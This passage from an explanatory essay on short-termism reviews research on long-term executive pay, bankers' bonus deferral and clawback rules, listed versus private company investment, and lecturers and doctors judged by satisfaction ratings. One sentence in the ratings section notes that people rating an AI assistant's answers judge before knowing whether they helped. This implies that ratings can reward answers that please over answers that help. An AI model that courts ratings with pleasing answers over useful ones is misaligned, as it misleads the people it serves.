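Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, found evidence that some boards set pay badly. They studied shareholder proposals asking American companies to give executives long-term incentives, such as restricted shares. The Wall Street Journal (2016) put the sample at 808 proposals between 1997 and 2012, but their comparison relies on those with close votes. A company where 50.1% of votes favoured the proposal should be much like one where 49.9% did. This deals with the problem that successful companies find it easier to plan ahead.

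On the day of the vote, companies where the proposal narrowly passed gained 1.14% in value relative to those where it narrowly failed. Profitability and sales growth at the companies that passed it dipped slightly in the following year and later rose. These companies also spent more on research and obtained more patents, including more that were either very successful or complete failures. We would expect this if executives had been avoiding good projects that were slow to pay off.

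American shareholder proposals are usually advisory, so some boards may have ignored the vote. If so, the benefit to the companies that changed their pay was probably larger than 1.14%. But investors may also have welcomed the vote as a sign that shareholders were watching the board. Flammer and Bansal warn that their results may not apply to companies without activist shareholders.

### The dispute over bankers' pay before 2008

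After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, many people blamed bonuses that had rewarded quick profits from investments that later failed. Others replied that bank executives had lost fortunes themselves, so they must have misjudged the risks. James Cayne, who ran the investment bank Bear Stearns until January 2008, held shares worth $963 million at their peak in 2007. They sold for $61 million when JPMorgan rescued the bank the following year. The chief executive of Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt that September, lost $931 million from the peak value of his shares.

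In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) added up what the top five executives at each bank took out between 2000 and 2008, excluding salaries.

| In 2009 dollars | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from shares and options | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value of stock left after the collapse | $29 million | $0 |
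| Total | $1,462 million | $1,014 million |
| Value of their holdings in 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |

Investors who held shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money, while the executives made large net gains. Neither bank took back any bonuses.

Both banks made executives wait five years before selling share awards, although Lehman's executives could exercise some options within about a year if the share price rose enough. A five-year wait does little to lengthen the horizon of someone who has been in the job for a decade. If she receives $1 million of shares every year, from the sixth year she also has $1 million of old shares to sell each year, so she has a reason to care about the current price.

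Bebchuk and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only an incentive to take excessive risks, and that the executives may have taken them for other reasons. The executives kept many shares they could have sold, so they evidently did not expect the collapse. Part of their gain was ordinary pay for nine years in top jobs, which they might also have earned running safer banks.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied 95 American banks and found that those whose chief executives had more money tied to the share price at the end of 2006 did worse in the crisis. The opposite would be expected if poor alignment with shareholders had caused the losses. When a chief executive's gain from a 1% rise in the share price was one standard deviation higher, the bank's share returns in 2007 and 2008 were 9.6 percentage points lower and its return on equity was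 10.5 points lower. Neither larger cash bonuses nor more options were associated with worse performance. The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares and the median one lost $5.1 million, and more than three-quarters reported no share sales.

This is good evidence that most bank chiefs were not knowingly enriching themselves at their shareholders' expense. It is weaker evidence about horizons, because the main measure treats shares an executive could sell tomorrow much like shares she must keep for years. Cause and effect may also be partly reversed. If a bank's risky lending had gone well up to 2006, its share price would have risen, increasing the value of its chief's holdings. Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for how highly the market valued each bank, which should reduce this problem.

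The two studies are compatible if shareholders wanted the risk. Taxpayers often bear part of the loss when a bank fails, but shareholders keep the profits when its bets succeed. A chief executive who served her shareholders faithfully would therefore take more risk than is good for the public. Like Roe's polluting firm, such a bank harms outsiders, and tying her pay to the share price over a longer period would not prevent that harm.

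### Making bankers wait by law

In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, adopted principles meant to stop pay schemes from encouraging excessive risk. The UK introduced its own pay code in 2010. Large banks there had to defer at least 40% of the bonuses of "material risk takers", the staff whose decisions could endanger the bank, and 60% for some of them. Banks generally deferred bonuses for three years, the minimum allowed. In 2016 regulators raised the minimum to five or seven years for some senior staff. Banks also had to be able to claw back bonuses for seven to ten years.

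Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, explain how such rules can backfire. Suppose each default in the loan example costs the bank 400. Careful screening makes a default 20 percentage points less likely, which saves the bank 80 on average, so the bank gains by paying the banker 60 to screen carefully. If a new rule makes the banker wait seven years for the pay, the cost of motivating the banker rises to 88, which is more than the screening saves. The bank then does better to stop paying for careful screening and accept more defaults.

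If there were no rule and taxpayers bore half of any loss, careful screening would save the bank only 40, so the bank would not pay 60 for it. Deferring pay for longer would not help, since it would only make care more expensive. But if regulators made shareholders put up enough of their own money to bear the whole loss, care would again be worth 80 to the bank. This is why Hoffmann and colleagues think regulators should turn to capital requirements first, and to pay rules only if those are not enough.

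The bank's choice also depends on what other employers would pay. Suppose the banker could earn 60 elsewhere, after allowing for her effort. The two-year bonus of 91 is also worth 60 to her today, after effort. If a rule imposes a five-year wait, the bonus of 81 is worth only 35 after effort, so the bank has to add 25 in salary to keep her. The bank's expected cost rises from 85 to about 97, and she keeps the salary even if the loan defaults.

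A moderate minimum wait for bonuses can still improve an employee's screening when other employers would pay her well. Their offers determine how much her total pay must be worth, so the bank gets more care from her by making the same value depend on a longer record. If fair screening takes a two-year wait and excellent screening takes three, a three-year minimum makes only fair screening more expensive, so the bank may choose excellent screening instead. A much longer minimum makes both more expensive, and it eventually discourages excellent screening more because excellent screening requires a larger bonus.

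If an employee has no good alternatives, even a short compulsory delay in pay may help or hurt, depending on how quickly bad decisions come to light. In a 2021 summary of the paper, Hoffmann and colleagues therefore warn against a single rule for executives, traders and risk managers. In their model, clawback of bonuses adds nothing, because a bank that has to delay paying them will already use everything it learns in the meantime. Clawback would add something only if it extended to salaries.

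Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, tested some effects of the 2016 change at six large UK banks by comparing staff who faced a longer wait with colleagues who did not. Total pay rose more for staff facing the longer wait, as would be expected if banks had to compensate them for it. Some of them may also have been promoted at the same time, which the data could not show. New rules in 2016 also made certain senior managers personally accountable for their areas, but pay rose among affected staff outside that group too. Banks had been deferring slightly more of some bonuses than the law required, and they cut this extra deferral by nearly half for the affected staff.

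Higher pay might be worth accepting in return for safer banks. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that UK banks' contribution to systemic risk, the danger of trouble spreading through the financial system, rose after the 2010 code, but by less than that of other UK firms. More bank chiefs also left voluntarily. Banks faced many other reforms in those years, so the pay code may not be the only cause of these results.

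Chicago Booth's *Does Limiting Bankers’ Pay Work?* reports that, in an earlier version of the study, the shares of affected companies rose 5% in the three days around the announcement of the stricter rules. This seems to conflict with Hoffmann and colleagues' model, in which a binding rule always costs shareholders money. Perhaps some boards had been setting pay badly, or investors had feared harsher rules.

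### Britain shortens the wait

In October 2025, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2025), which supervises UK banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority announced that the best-paid senior managers' minimum wait for the last of a bonus would fall from seven years to four. Under the old rules, these managers also waited up to another year before they could sell any shares in it. Senior managers could also receive their first instalment after one year instead of three. The regulators had originally proposed a five-year minimum for this group, but chose four after hearing from the industry.

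The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) reports that, in recent years, 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking came to light within four years of the decision, but less than half did so within three. The regulators also wanted simpler rules that would help banks compete for staff. In other major financial centres, bonuses are typically deferred for three to five years, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA and PRA halve banker bonus deferral periods*. The regulators also hoped that banks would move some pay from salaries back into bonuses, which are easier to cut.

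The 70% figure supports waiting four years rather than three, but it isn't enough to decide between four and seven. Suppose that 70% of the defaults in the loan example appeared by year four and the rest by year seven. The expected cost of motivating the banker would be 97 with a four-year wait and 88 with a seven-year wait, so the longer wait would be better. If only 85% had appeared by year seven, the seven-year wait would cost 105 and the four-year wait would be better. The PRA's figure may also be too high, because it cannot include recent mistakes that nobody has discovered yet.

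The move to earlier instalments may matter more than the overall length of deferral. For a senior manager with a £1 million bonus, the old rules deferred 60%, or £600,000. The new rules defer 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest, or £468,000 in total. If the bank pays the deferred part in equal yearly instalments, £480,000 would still have been outstanding after the third-year payment under the old rules, but only £117,000 under the new ones. According to the PRA's own figures, more than half of bad outcomes have yet to appear by then.

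The regulators reply that banks should freeze payments during an investigation and can cut bonuses awarded for other years. If those measures are not enough, they rely on clawback, which is the hardest of these tools to use. They also let banks apply the shorter schedule to bonuses from earlier years, although this cannot improve decisions staff have already made.

### Clawback in the United States

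American law relies more on clawback and ties it to errors in the accounts. Since 2002 the SEC has been able to recover a year's bonuses and profits on share sales from a chief executive or finance chief if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, even if the misconduct was someone else's. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, a former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the company's fraud.

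A rule that the SEC adopted in 2022 goes further. If a listed company has to correct its financial statements, it must recover any excess incentive pay its executives received in the previous three years, even if nobody was at fault. For example, an executive who received $1 million for reaching a profit target owes $300,000 if the corrected figures would have earned her $700,000. Companies had until December 2023 to adopt a recovery policy.

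A rule that recovers bonuses when a company corrects its accounts discourages false reporting but does little about short-termism. An executive who cancels research to meet her earnings target has reported the company's profit correctly, so there is nothing to correct and she keeps her bonus. The rule may even make such cuts more attractive, because it makes adjusting the accounts riskier. It also excludes shares that vest only with time.

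Boards can write broader terms into their own contracts. After Wells Fargo staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board cancelled $41 million of unvested shares belonging to the chief executive, John Stumpf, in 2016 and clawed back another $28 million in 2017. Most of the penalty came from pay that Stumpf had not yet received.

### Too much caution and too much at once

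A banker who loses her bonus whenever a loan defaults can protect it by lending only to the safest customers. If the bank in the example paid 67 for any three years without a default, she could earn it by making no loans. The bank therefore has to reward her for finding borrowers as well as for checking them, and *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, by Inderst, Hoffmann and Opp, models an employee who must do both. Fahlenbrach and Stulz point out that a chief executive with a large stake in her bank may similarly avoid risks that would be profitable for shareholders. Taxpayers might welcome such caution at a bank, but at a drug company it could mean fewer new medicines.

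A long deferral can also bring back short-termism when it ends. An executive whose $5 million of shares all vest on one day faces a strong form of the temptation that Edmans and colleagues studied. If the same shares vest evenly over five years, only $1 million vests at a time, but she has something to sell every year, as executives at Lehman did. She could avoid both problems by keeping most of her shares until some years after she leaves. But she would then also bear the risk of her successor's mistakes, and would probably ask for more pay in return.

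## Whether listed companies invest less than private ones

A chief executive who cuts research before her shares vest may cost one company a few million dollars. Such decisions would matter much more if they added up to a general shortage of investment. To find out whether they do, we would need to know how much listed companies would invest without stock market pressure. Private companies are the closest comparison, because their shares don't trade on an exchange and few outsiders follow their earnings.

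Private companies' owners can also watch managers more closely, or manage the company themselves. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) reports that 94% of larger private American firms had fewer than ten shareholders, and that the controlling shareholder managed 83% of them. The median chief executive of a listed company owned 0.66% of the company.

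The comparison is difficult because the two groups differ in many other ways. In the same data, the average listed company had assets of $2.9 billion and the average private one $13.5 million. Private companies also tend to be younger and to work in different industries. Most importantly, listed companies can raise money more easily, which should lead them to invest more. If easier finance raised their investment by 10% and short-term pressure lowered it by 4%, they would still invest about 6% more than private companies, even though the pressure was doing harm.

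### Accountants' files and tax returns

Asker and colleagues used a database of private companies' accounts, supplied by the companies' accounting firms. They matched each listed company with a private one in the same industry and of similar size, giving 2,595 listed and 1,476 private companies. Between 2002 and 2011, fixed assets such as buildings and equipment grew by an average of 6.8% of total assets a year at the private companies and 3.7% at the listed ones.

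The private companies might have been wasting money, so Asker and colleagues also looked at how investment responded to sales growth, their measure of new opportunities. When sales grew 10 percentage points faster, private companies invested an extra 1.2% of their assets and listed companies only an extra 0.3%. This difference disappeared in industries where share prices did not react to earnings news, and was largest where they reacted most. Managers who wanted a quiet life would have no reason to respond less in industries where share prices react more to earnings news, so the pattern points to short-termism.

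But the database had no figures for R&D, and most of the matched listed companies were very small. The largest tenth of listed companies responded to investment opportunities more strongly than the private ones. Since the largest companies do much of the investing, the study is a poor guide to total investment.

Using US tax returns, however, Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) found in *Investment differences between public and private firms* that listed and private companies invested similar amounts in physical capital, but that listed companies spent roughly 50% more on R&D relative to their assets. An earlier version, *The Long and the Short of It* (Feldman, Kawano and colleagues, 2019), also followed companies that joined the stock market. After they listed, the share of their investment that went to R&D rose by 17 percentage points and stayed higher for at least ten years. Listing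 may not have caused this increase, because a company that plans a large research programme may list to pay for it.

The two studies conflict over buildings and equipment, but not over research, which Asker and colleagues could not measure. The conflict may be partly because Asker and colleagues also counted assets a company gained by buying another business. The tax records are probably the better guide to how much each group invests, since they come from a representative sample and both groups fill in the same forms.

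In all the studies, listed companies hold back investment more in industries where share prices are more sensitive to earnings. In the tax data, listed companies in these industries spent less on research and long-lived equipment and more on short-lived assets, although they still spent more on research than private companies did. We would expect this if short-term pressure were real but weaker than the advantages of being listed.

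### Drilling for gas and oil

Comparisons are easier within a single industry where every company sells the same product at much the same price. In *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, Gilje and Taillard (2016) studied 74,670 projects in the American natural gas industry and found that private companies changed their drilling 60% less in response to gas prices than listed companies did. The difference arose when prices were high and more wells were worth drilling.

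Shale gas discoveries, which are expensive to exploit, widened the gap. In the counties affected, listed companies increased their drilling by 80.5%, while private companies on average did not increase theirs. Private owners often sold their shale land to listed companies instead. Listed companies' share prices tended to rise when they bought gas assets from private ones, so investors did not consider the purchases wasteful. Gilje and Taillard conclude that access to capital explains much of the difference.

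More recent data on oil show the reverse. *Investment Dynamics and Market Power In the U.S. Oil and Gas Industry* (Song, 2025) examined about 356,000 wells drilled between 2010 and 2023. Listed and private companies behaved similarly until oil prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015. From 2016, when the oil price rose by $1, private companies drilled 2.9% more but listed ones only 1.5% more. Analysts had begun to press listed companies for "capital discipline", which meant returning cash to shareholders instead of expanding.

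Investors had some reason to ask for this. Over the 2010s, money invested in listed oil and gas producers grew by only 19% in total, while money in the S&P 500 tripled. Song's main explanation is that large listed companies hold back because extra drilling would raise what they pay for rigs and crews. Such restraint would benefit their shareholders at the expense of people who buy oil. Shareholders paid for a drilling boom and then demanded restraint, so the stock market has no fixed effect on investment even within one industry.

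### Innovation after a listing

Research spending is a poor measure of research quality. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) compared companies that joined the stock market with those that applied to join and then withdrew. The two groups could differ because weak companies withdraw, so Bernstein used movements in the NASDAQ share index while each company was sounding out investors to isolate the effect of listing. A few weeks of falling share prices make a company more likely to withdraw but should not otherwise affect its inventions years later.

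The quality of companies' own innovation fell after they listed. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. In a draft paper, Bernstein (2011) estimated that the novelty of these companies' innovation fell by 50% relative to companies that stayed private. But the listed companies also hired new inventors and bought innovations from elsewhere, so their shareholders may not have lost out. Some inventors may have left because the listing had made them rich.

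In *Innovation Strategy of Private Firms*, Gao, Hsu and Li (2018) found that between 1997 and 2008, listed companies' patents relied more on existing knowledge, while private companies' patents were broader and more exploratory. The stock market's shorter investment horizon was a key explanation among those they tested. Listed companies may therefore spend more on research than private ones but take fewer risks with it.

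### When the shorter project is the better choice

A company could clearly prefer quick projects without making a mistake. In Thakor's model, managers prefer long projects, but some companies do better by forbidding long ones.

Suppose a company hires a manager to find a good project. Searching takes effort that she values at 6, and it succeeds 60% of the time. If she finds nothing, she can admit it or propose a bad project, which the company cannot tell from a good one. The company must pay her after a year, when the results of a short project are known but a long project has given only a rough indication of how it will turn out.

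| Invented figures | Short project | Long project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a good project looks successful after a year | 90% | 80% |
| Chance that a bad project looks successful after a year | 50% | 60% |
| Bonus if the project looks successful | 25 | 50 |
| Payment if she admits she found nothing | 12.5 | 30 |
| Her expected pay | 18.5 | 36 |

When projects are long, finding a good one does less to improve the manager's chance of a bonus, so the bonus must be larger to get her to search. But a larger bonus also makes it more tempting to propose a bad project in the hope of getting the bonus anyway, so the company has to pay her more for admitting that she found nothing.

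The long project costs the company 17.5 more in expected pay. Since her search succeeds 60% of the time, a good long project must be worth at least 29 more than a good short one to justify this. A small company may have no such project, but a large one probably will, because the gain grows with the size of the project while the effort required of her does not. In Thakor's model, the smallest companies therefore choose short projects and the largest choose long ones.

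Short projects also show sooner which managers are good at the job. Companies that use short projects can therefore attract talented managers more easily, although large companies may later hire away those with the best records.

The argument depends on having to pay the manager before the long project's results are known. Deferring her pay would help, but Thakor assumes managers are impatient, which makes deferral expensive. The problem is real, since the typical American employee has been in the same job for 4.6 years, while a new drug often takes more than ten years to pay off.

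An owner who runs her own company doesn't have this problem. Thakor's model could therefore explain why a small listed company invests less for the long term than a private one of the same size, even if neither is making a mistake. It is less useful for explaining why finance chiefs would delay a worthwhile project to meet this quarter's earnings target.

### Four decades of warnings

Critics have said since about 1980 that American companies neglect the future. The finance professor Steven Kaplan argues in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2017) that if the critics were right, profits should have been poor by then. Instead, profits were near their highest share of the economy since 1951.

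Venture capital funds back young companies and can wait ten years or more for a return. If listed companies were neglecting good long-term projects, these funds should have been able to take them up, grow quickly and earn unusually high returns. But outside the internet boom, the money committed to them each year stayed at roughly 0.1% to 0.2% of the stock market's value, and funds started between 2003 and 2008 did only modestly better than the S&P 500.

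Investors also value distant profits highly. More than 180 biotechnology companies went public between 2013 and 2016, and only 4% were profitable. When Amazon was worth $400 billion, about 75% of that value depended on profits expected at least a decade later, according to FCLTGlobal's *Corporate short-termism is a frustratingly slippery idea*, a repost of a 2017 article from The Economist.

This is good evidence that stock market investors look beyond the next quarter. It is weaker evidence against the kind of short-termism Stein described, which should be strongest at mature companies and weakest at companies like these. Venture capital investment also does not make up for a mature manufacturer's failure to maintain its machinery.

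High profits could also have other causes, such as weaker competition, and they do not show what profits would have been with more investment. Kaplan also points out that investors should pay less for companies that have invested too little in growth, yet share prices were 28.7 times average past earnings, compared with a historical median of 16.1. But Kaplan also says that interest rates after inflation may have fallen by about three percentage points since the early 1980s. That could explain nearly all of the rise in share prices relative to earnings without any improvement in expected growth.

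The law professor Mark Roe looked for damage from stock market short-termism in national investment figures. *Looking for the Economy-Wide Effects of Stock Market Short-Termism* (Roe, 2022) reports that corporate R&D has grown faster than the American economy since the 1970s. Capital spending has declined, but it has declined faster in Europe and Japan, where stock markets matter less. Large companies have spent heavily on buybacks, but they have also borrowed heavily, and their cash holdings have reached near-record levels.

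*Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (Roe, 2020) concedes that investment might have been higher still without short-term pressure. But it argues that harm to some listed companies need not harm the whole economy, because private companies and other listed ones can take up the projects they drop. Studies of individual companies cannot rule this out, even if they measure the harm to those companies perfectly.

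### Spending on AI

The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation makes the latest argument of this kind, using investment in artificial intelligence. It argues that if quarterly reporting discouraged long-term investment, listed companies would spend too little on expensive projects that take years to pay off, but they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and expected to invest $720 billion to $740 billion over the year, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

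The Committee adds that investors reward such spending with higher valuations, but their reaction has been more mixed. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry* (2026) reported in July that investors in Google's parent company were more concerned about its AI spending than pleased by an 82% rise in its cloud revenue. Google did not lower its spending plans in October. This supports the Committee's case better than investors' approval would, because a listed company kept investing heavily when its shareholders were uneasy.

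Still, four giant companies are weak evidence about the thousands of others that report quarterly. Asker and colleagues had already found that the largest companies respond strongly to investment opportunities. Oil companies were under pressure to hold back investment during some of the same years. A company can also spend freely on a fashionable project that investors are watching while neglecting maintenance or staff training that they cannot see.

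Spending on data centres also reduces quarterly earnings less at first than the same spending on research. If a company spends $12 billion on equipment that it expects to last six years, it deducts about $500 million from each quarter's profit. If it spends $12 billion on research in one quarter, it deducts the full amount that quarter. Consistent with this, Terry found that companies near their earnings targets cut research but not spending on buildings and equipment.

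Short-termism could also cause heavy spending. Feldman and colleagues cite a 1993 model by Lucian Bebchuk and Lars Stole in which managers may invest too much or too little, depending on what investors can observe. If investors can see how much a company spends on AI but not how well it spends, a manager may overspend to make them think her projects are good. Nobody can tell yet whether this is happening, because most of the returns are still to come.

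### How large a loss could stay hidden

Kaplan's and Roe's evidence makes it hard to believe that short-termism has severely damaged the American economy, but a smaller loss could easily go unnoticed. If short-term pressure lowers annual growth by 0.05 percentage points, as Terry estimates, output after 40 years would be only about 2% lower than without it. Changes in technology, interest rates and competition over that time would hide a loss of this size in national figures.

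If every listed company had cut its capital spending by a fifth, the drop Kraft and colleagues found among companies made to report more often, we would expect the tax data to show listed companies investing much less than private ones. The data don't show this, although listed companies' easier access to money could be offsetting part of the effect.

The evidence that pressure changes particular decisions, such as research budgets near an earnings target, is therefore much stronger than the evidence of a general decline in investment. This favors cheap remedies aimed at those decisions over an expensive overhaul of the stock market. Roe argues that a government worried about innovation should look first at its own support for research, which has fallen since the financial crisis.

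## Teachers and doctors judged by satisfaction ratings

Many universities use students' ratings when they decide which lecturers to hire and promote. American hospitals can earn more from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, if patients rate them well. According to slides from UCLA, patient surveys made up 30% of a hospital's score under this payment scheme in the 2014 financial year. Students and patients usually give their ratings before they can know how much the teaching or treatment has helped them. The same is true of people who rate an AI assistant's answers.

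A shareholder takes no part in a company's work and sees only the figures that its managers have prepared. If she trusts them too much she loses money, so she has a reason to discount flattering figures, and other traders can profit from correcting her mistake. A student, by contrast, has sat through the lectures and knows things that no accounts would show, such as whether the explanations made sense. But she has also had to do the homework, and she hasn't yet needed what it taught her. If her rating is wrong, she loses nothing and nobody gains by correcting it.

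### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

It is usually hard to tell whether highly rated lecturers teach well, because students choose their courses and lecturers set their own exams. Neither is true of introductory calculus at the United States Air Force Academy, a military university with about 4,500 students. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used the academy's records on 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007.

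The academy assigns students to instructors at random, except that it spreads women and recruited athletes evenly across classes. Carrell and West ran 160 statistical tests of this and found signs of non-random assignment in four, fewer than the eight expected by chance.

All the calculus instructors follow the same syllabus and give the same exam. They also mark it together, with one instructor marking question 1 for everybody and another marking question 2, so a generous instructor can do little to raise her own students' marks. Students must take further courses that build on calculus, including several in engineering, even if they want to study humanities. Students whom a bad instructor has put off the subject therefore still take the later courses, where the damage can show.

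An instructor who was one standard deviation better than average at raising calculus marks raised them by 0.05 standard deviations, about half a mark out of 100. Instructors had an equally large effect on their students' marks in the later courses. But the instructors whose students did well in calculus were generally not the ones whose students did well afterwards.

Students preferred the instructors who raised their calculus marks. When Carrell and West ranked the instructors, student ratings correlated positively with results in calculus (0.36) but negatively with results in later courses (−0.31). The instructor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth for ratings.

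The direct estimate of the link between an instructor's effect on calculus marks and her effect on later marks is slightly negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. It is therefore safer to conclude only that the gains in calculus didn't last. The harm from any one popular instructor was also tiny. When an instructor was rated a point higher for effectiveness, her students' later marks were at most 0.02 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of a mark out of 100.

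Carrell and West can only speculate about the reasons. Instructors see the exam in advance, so less experienced ones may stick to what it covers while others teach more broadly. Students whose instructors had more than three years' experience did do worse in calculus and better in later courses. Students coached for an exam may also pick up poor study habits, or think they are better at mathematics than they are. Or students disappointed with their calculus mark may have worked harder afterwards, in which case the popular instructors may have taught just as well as the others.

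### Bocconi and the cost of effort

A study of a more ordinary university found a similar result. *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011; journal version 2014) followed students who entered Bocconi University in Milan in 1998. Bocconi randomly assigned them to a class for each compulsory course, and all classes in a course had the same syllabus and exam.

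Braga and colleagues judged teachers by how their students did in later courses. The gap between the best and worst teacher of a course averaged 0.23 standard deviations in later marks, or about 3% of the average mark. They estimate that this gap would change a graduate's starting pay by 1.4%, or €160 to €200 a year.

A teacher who was one standard deviation more effective got a rating for overall quality about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move her from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the exam for the course they taught got better ratings. Some of those teachers may have marked leniently, since teachers at Bocconi marked their own students' papers. But students filled in the questionnaires before the exam, so they could reward a teacher only for the marks they expected.

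Adjusting for students' earlier marks barely changed which teachers seemed effective. This counts against the idea that students of bad teachers simply worked harder later to repair their record.

Braga and colleagues explain the low ratings with a model in which good teaching makes students work. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it operates. Suppose a demanding teacher's students earn one mark for each unit of effort, while a teacher who drills exam questions gets everybody 2 marks with no effort. A student's satisfaction is

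*mark − effort² / (2 × ability)*

so effort costs a weaker student more. With the demanding teacher, each student does best by choosing effort equal to her ability.

| | Weaker student (ability 2) | Stronger student (ability 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Mark with the demanding teacher | 2 | 6 |
| Satisfaction with the demanding teacher | 1 | 3 |
| Mark with the exam driller | 2 | 2 |
| Satisfaction with the exam driller | 2 | 2 |

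The weaker student gets the same mark from the demanding teacher as from the one who asks nothing of her. She prefers the undemanding teacher, although only the demanding one has taught her something she can use next year. The stronger student prefers the demanding teacher.

If this is right, ratings should be a better guide in classes with more able students, and marks should vary more in the classes of effective teachers. The Bocconi data showed both. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, which suggests that a rating partly reflects how the student feels at the time.

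A student might reasonably give up €200 a year to avoid a term of hard work, in which case the undemanding teacher has served her well. Braga and colleagues reply that few people think universities should aim to maximise satisfaction instead of learning. A simpler reply is that she can't make this choice sensibly without knowing what the easier course will cost her.

Neither study shows that lecturers change their teaching to improve their ratings. In the Bocconi model each teacher has a fixed style, and the harm comes from promoting the wrong people. WUTC (2014), a public radio station, reported Michele Pellizzari's view that ratings may also motivate bad teaching. That is plausible, since Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask result predicts that lecturers will put more effort into whatever earns the reward. But confirming it would require comparing lecturers who face stronger and weaker pressure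 from ratings.

### Satisfied patients who died sooner

The best-known warning about patient ratings is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012). It used a national survey of 51,946 American adults who had seen a doctor in the past year. Respondents reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and they rated their care overall. The study compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied, adjusting for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care.

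| Most satisfied quarter compared with least satisfied | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total health spending in the following year | +8.8% | +1.6% to +16.6% |
| Spending on prescription drugs in the following year | +9.1% | +2.3% to +16.4% |
| Odds of a hospital admission in the following year | +12% | +2% to +23% |
| Odds of an emergency department visit in the following year | −8% | −16% to 0% |
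| Risk of death over an average of 3.9 years | +26% | +5% to +53% |

About 3.8% of the patients whose survival the study could track died, so the last line means roughly one extra death per 100 patients. Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by giving them unnecessary tests and treatments, some of which do harm.

The data cannot show that higher satisfaction caused more deaths, because the study did not randomly assign it. A seriously ill patient may see her doctor often, come to depend on him, rate him highly and then die of her illness. Fenton and colleagues considered this possibility. The most satisfied patients were in better health on average, and the difference in death rates grew to 44% when the study left out people with poor health and several chronic diseases. But surveys measure illness crudely, and after adjustment, people who rated their own health as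 poor were more likely to be in the most satisfied group than people who rated it as good.

Death rates also did not rise steadily with satisfaction, although we would expect them to if pleasing patients raised their risk of dying. The second and third quarters had death rates only 8% and 2% above that of the least satisfied quarter, and neither difference was statistically significant.

*Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient-Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* reanalyzed the same survey and found that satisfaction predicted only deaths that medical care could not have prevented. Of the five satisfaction questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was significantly associated with death. Doctors may well spend longer with patients they cannot cure, which would produce this result even if satisfying patients did no harm. More than half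 the patients also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction ranking within a year, so one year's answers are a poor measure of how a doctor treats someone over time.

### Do doctors give patients what they ask for?

One part of Fenton and colleagues' explanation has better support. They cite earlier studies, including one on antibiotics for chest infections, in which patients often asked for care of little or no benefit, doctors often agreed, and the patients were more satisfied. Another study they cite found that doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for new back pain, which rarely help. Those doctors may have differed in other ways too, but the research on lecturers lacks this kind of comparison.

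A doctor can refuse a request without losing the patient's goodwill. Fenton and colleagues also cite research in which patients stayed satisfied if the doctor dealt with the worry behind the request. But this takes longer, and a doctor with a full waiting room may find it easier to write the prescription.

Giving more unnecessary care doesn't seem to raise a doctor's ratings overall. *Association of Low-Value Care Exposure With Health Care Experience Ratings* compared groups of patients who shared a primary care doctor and found that groups that received more low-value care did not give meaningfully better ratings. The one notable difference was that these groups complained more about appointments running late, perhaps because overstretched practices order tests when they have no time to think.

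These findings are compatible. A patient who wants antibiotics may be pleased to get them, but doctors themselves suggest many unnecessary tests, and a doctor's average rating across all her patients depends on many other things. A doctor could therefore prescribe what patients ask for because she believes it improves her ratings, even if it barely does.

### When good experience and good care go together

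Most research on patients' experience conflicts with Fenton and colleagues' findings. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (2013) covered 55 studies and found consistently positive links with safety and effectiveness. Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues (2014), in *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality*, reported that patients with better experiences followed medical advice more closely and had better clinical results. Medicare spent $2,698 less per patient on major surgery at highly rated hospitals, according to research cited in *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*.

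King, Ainley and colleagues (2026) reach more cautious conclusions in the newest review, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*. They found 30 relevant studies, almost all of which measured experience with surveys. Seven consistently linked better experience with better safety, six found no link and 17 had mixed results. None linked better experience with worse safety. They rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, and none of the studies was a randomised trial.

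The objection to Fenton and colleagues also applies here. A hospital with enough nurses will probably be both safer and more pleasant, even if neither quality causes the other. Ratings can still help people choose a hospital, because they can indicate safety without causing it. The shared cause matters more when a hospital tries to improve its score. Hiring nurses might make patients safer, but better food would raise the score without making them safer.

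### Where the useful service is unpleasant

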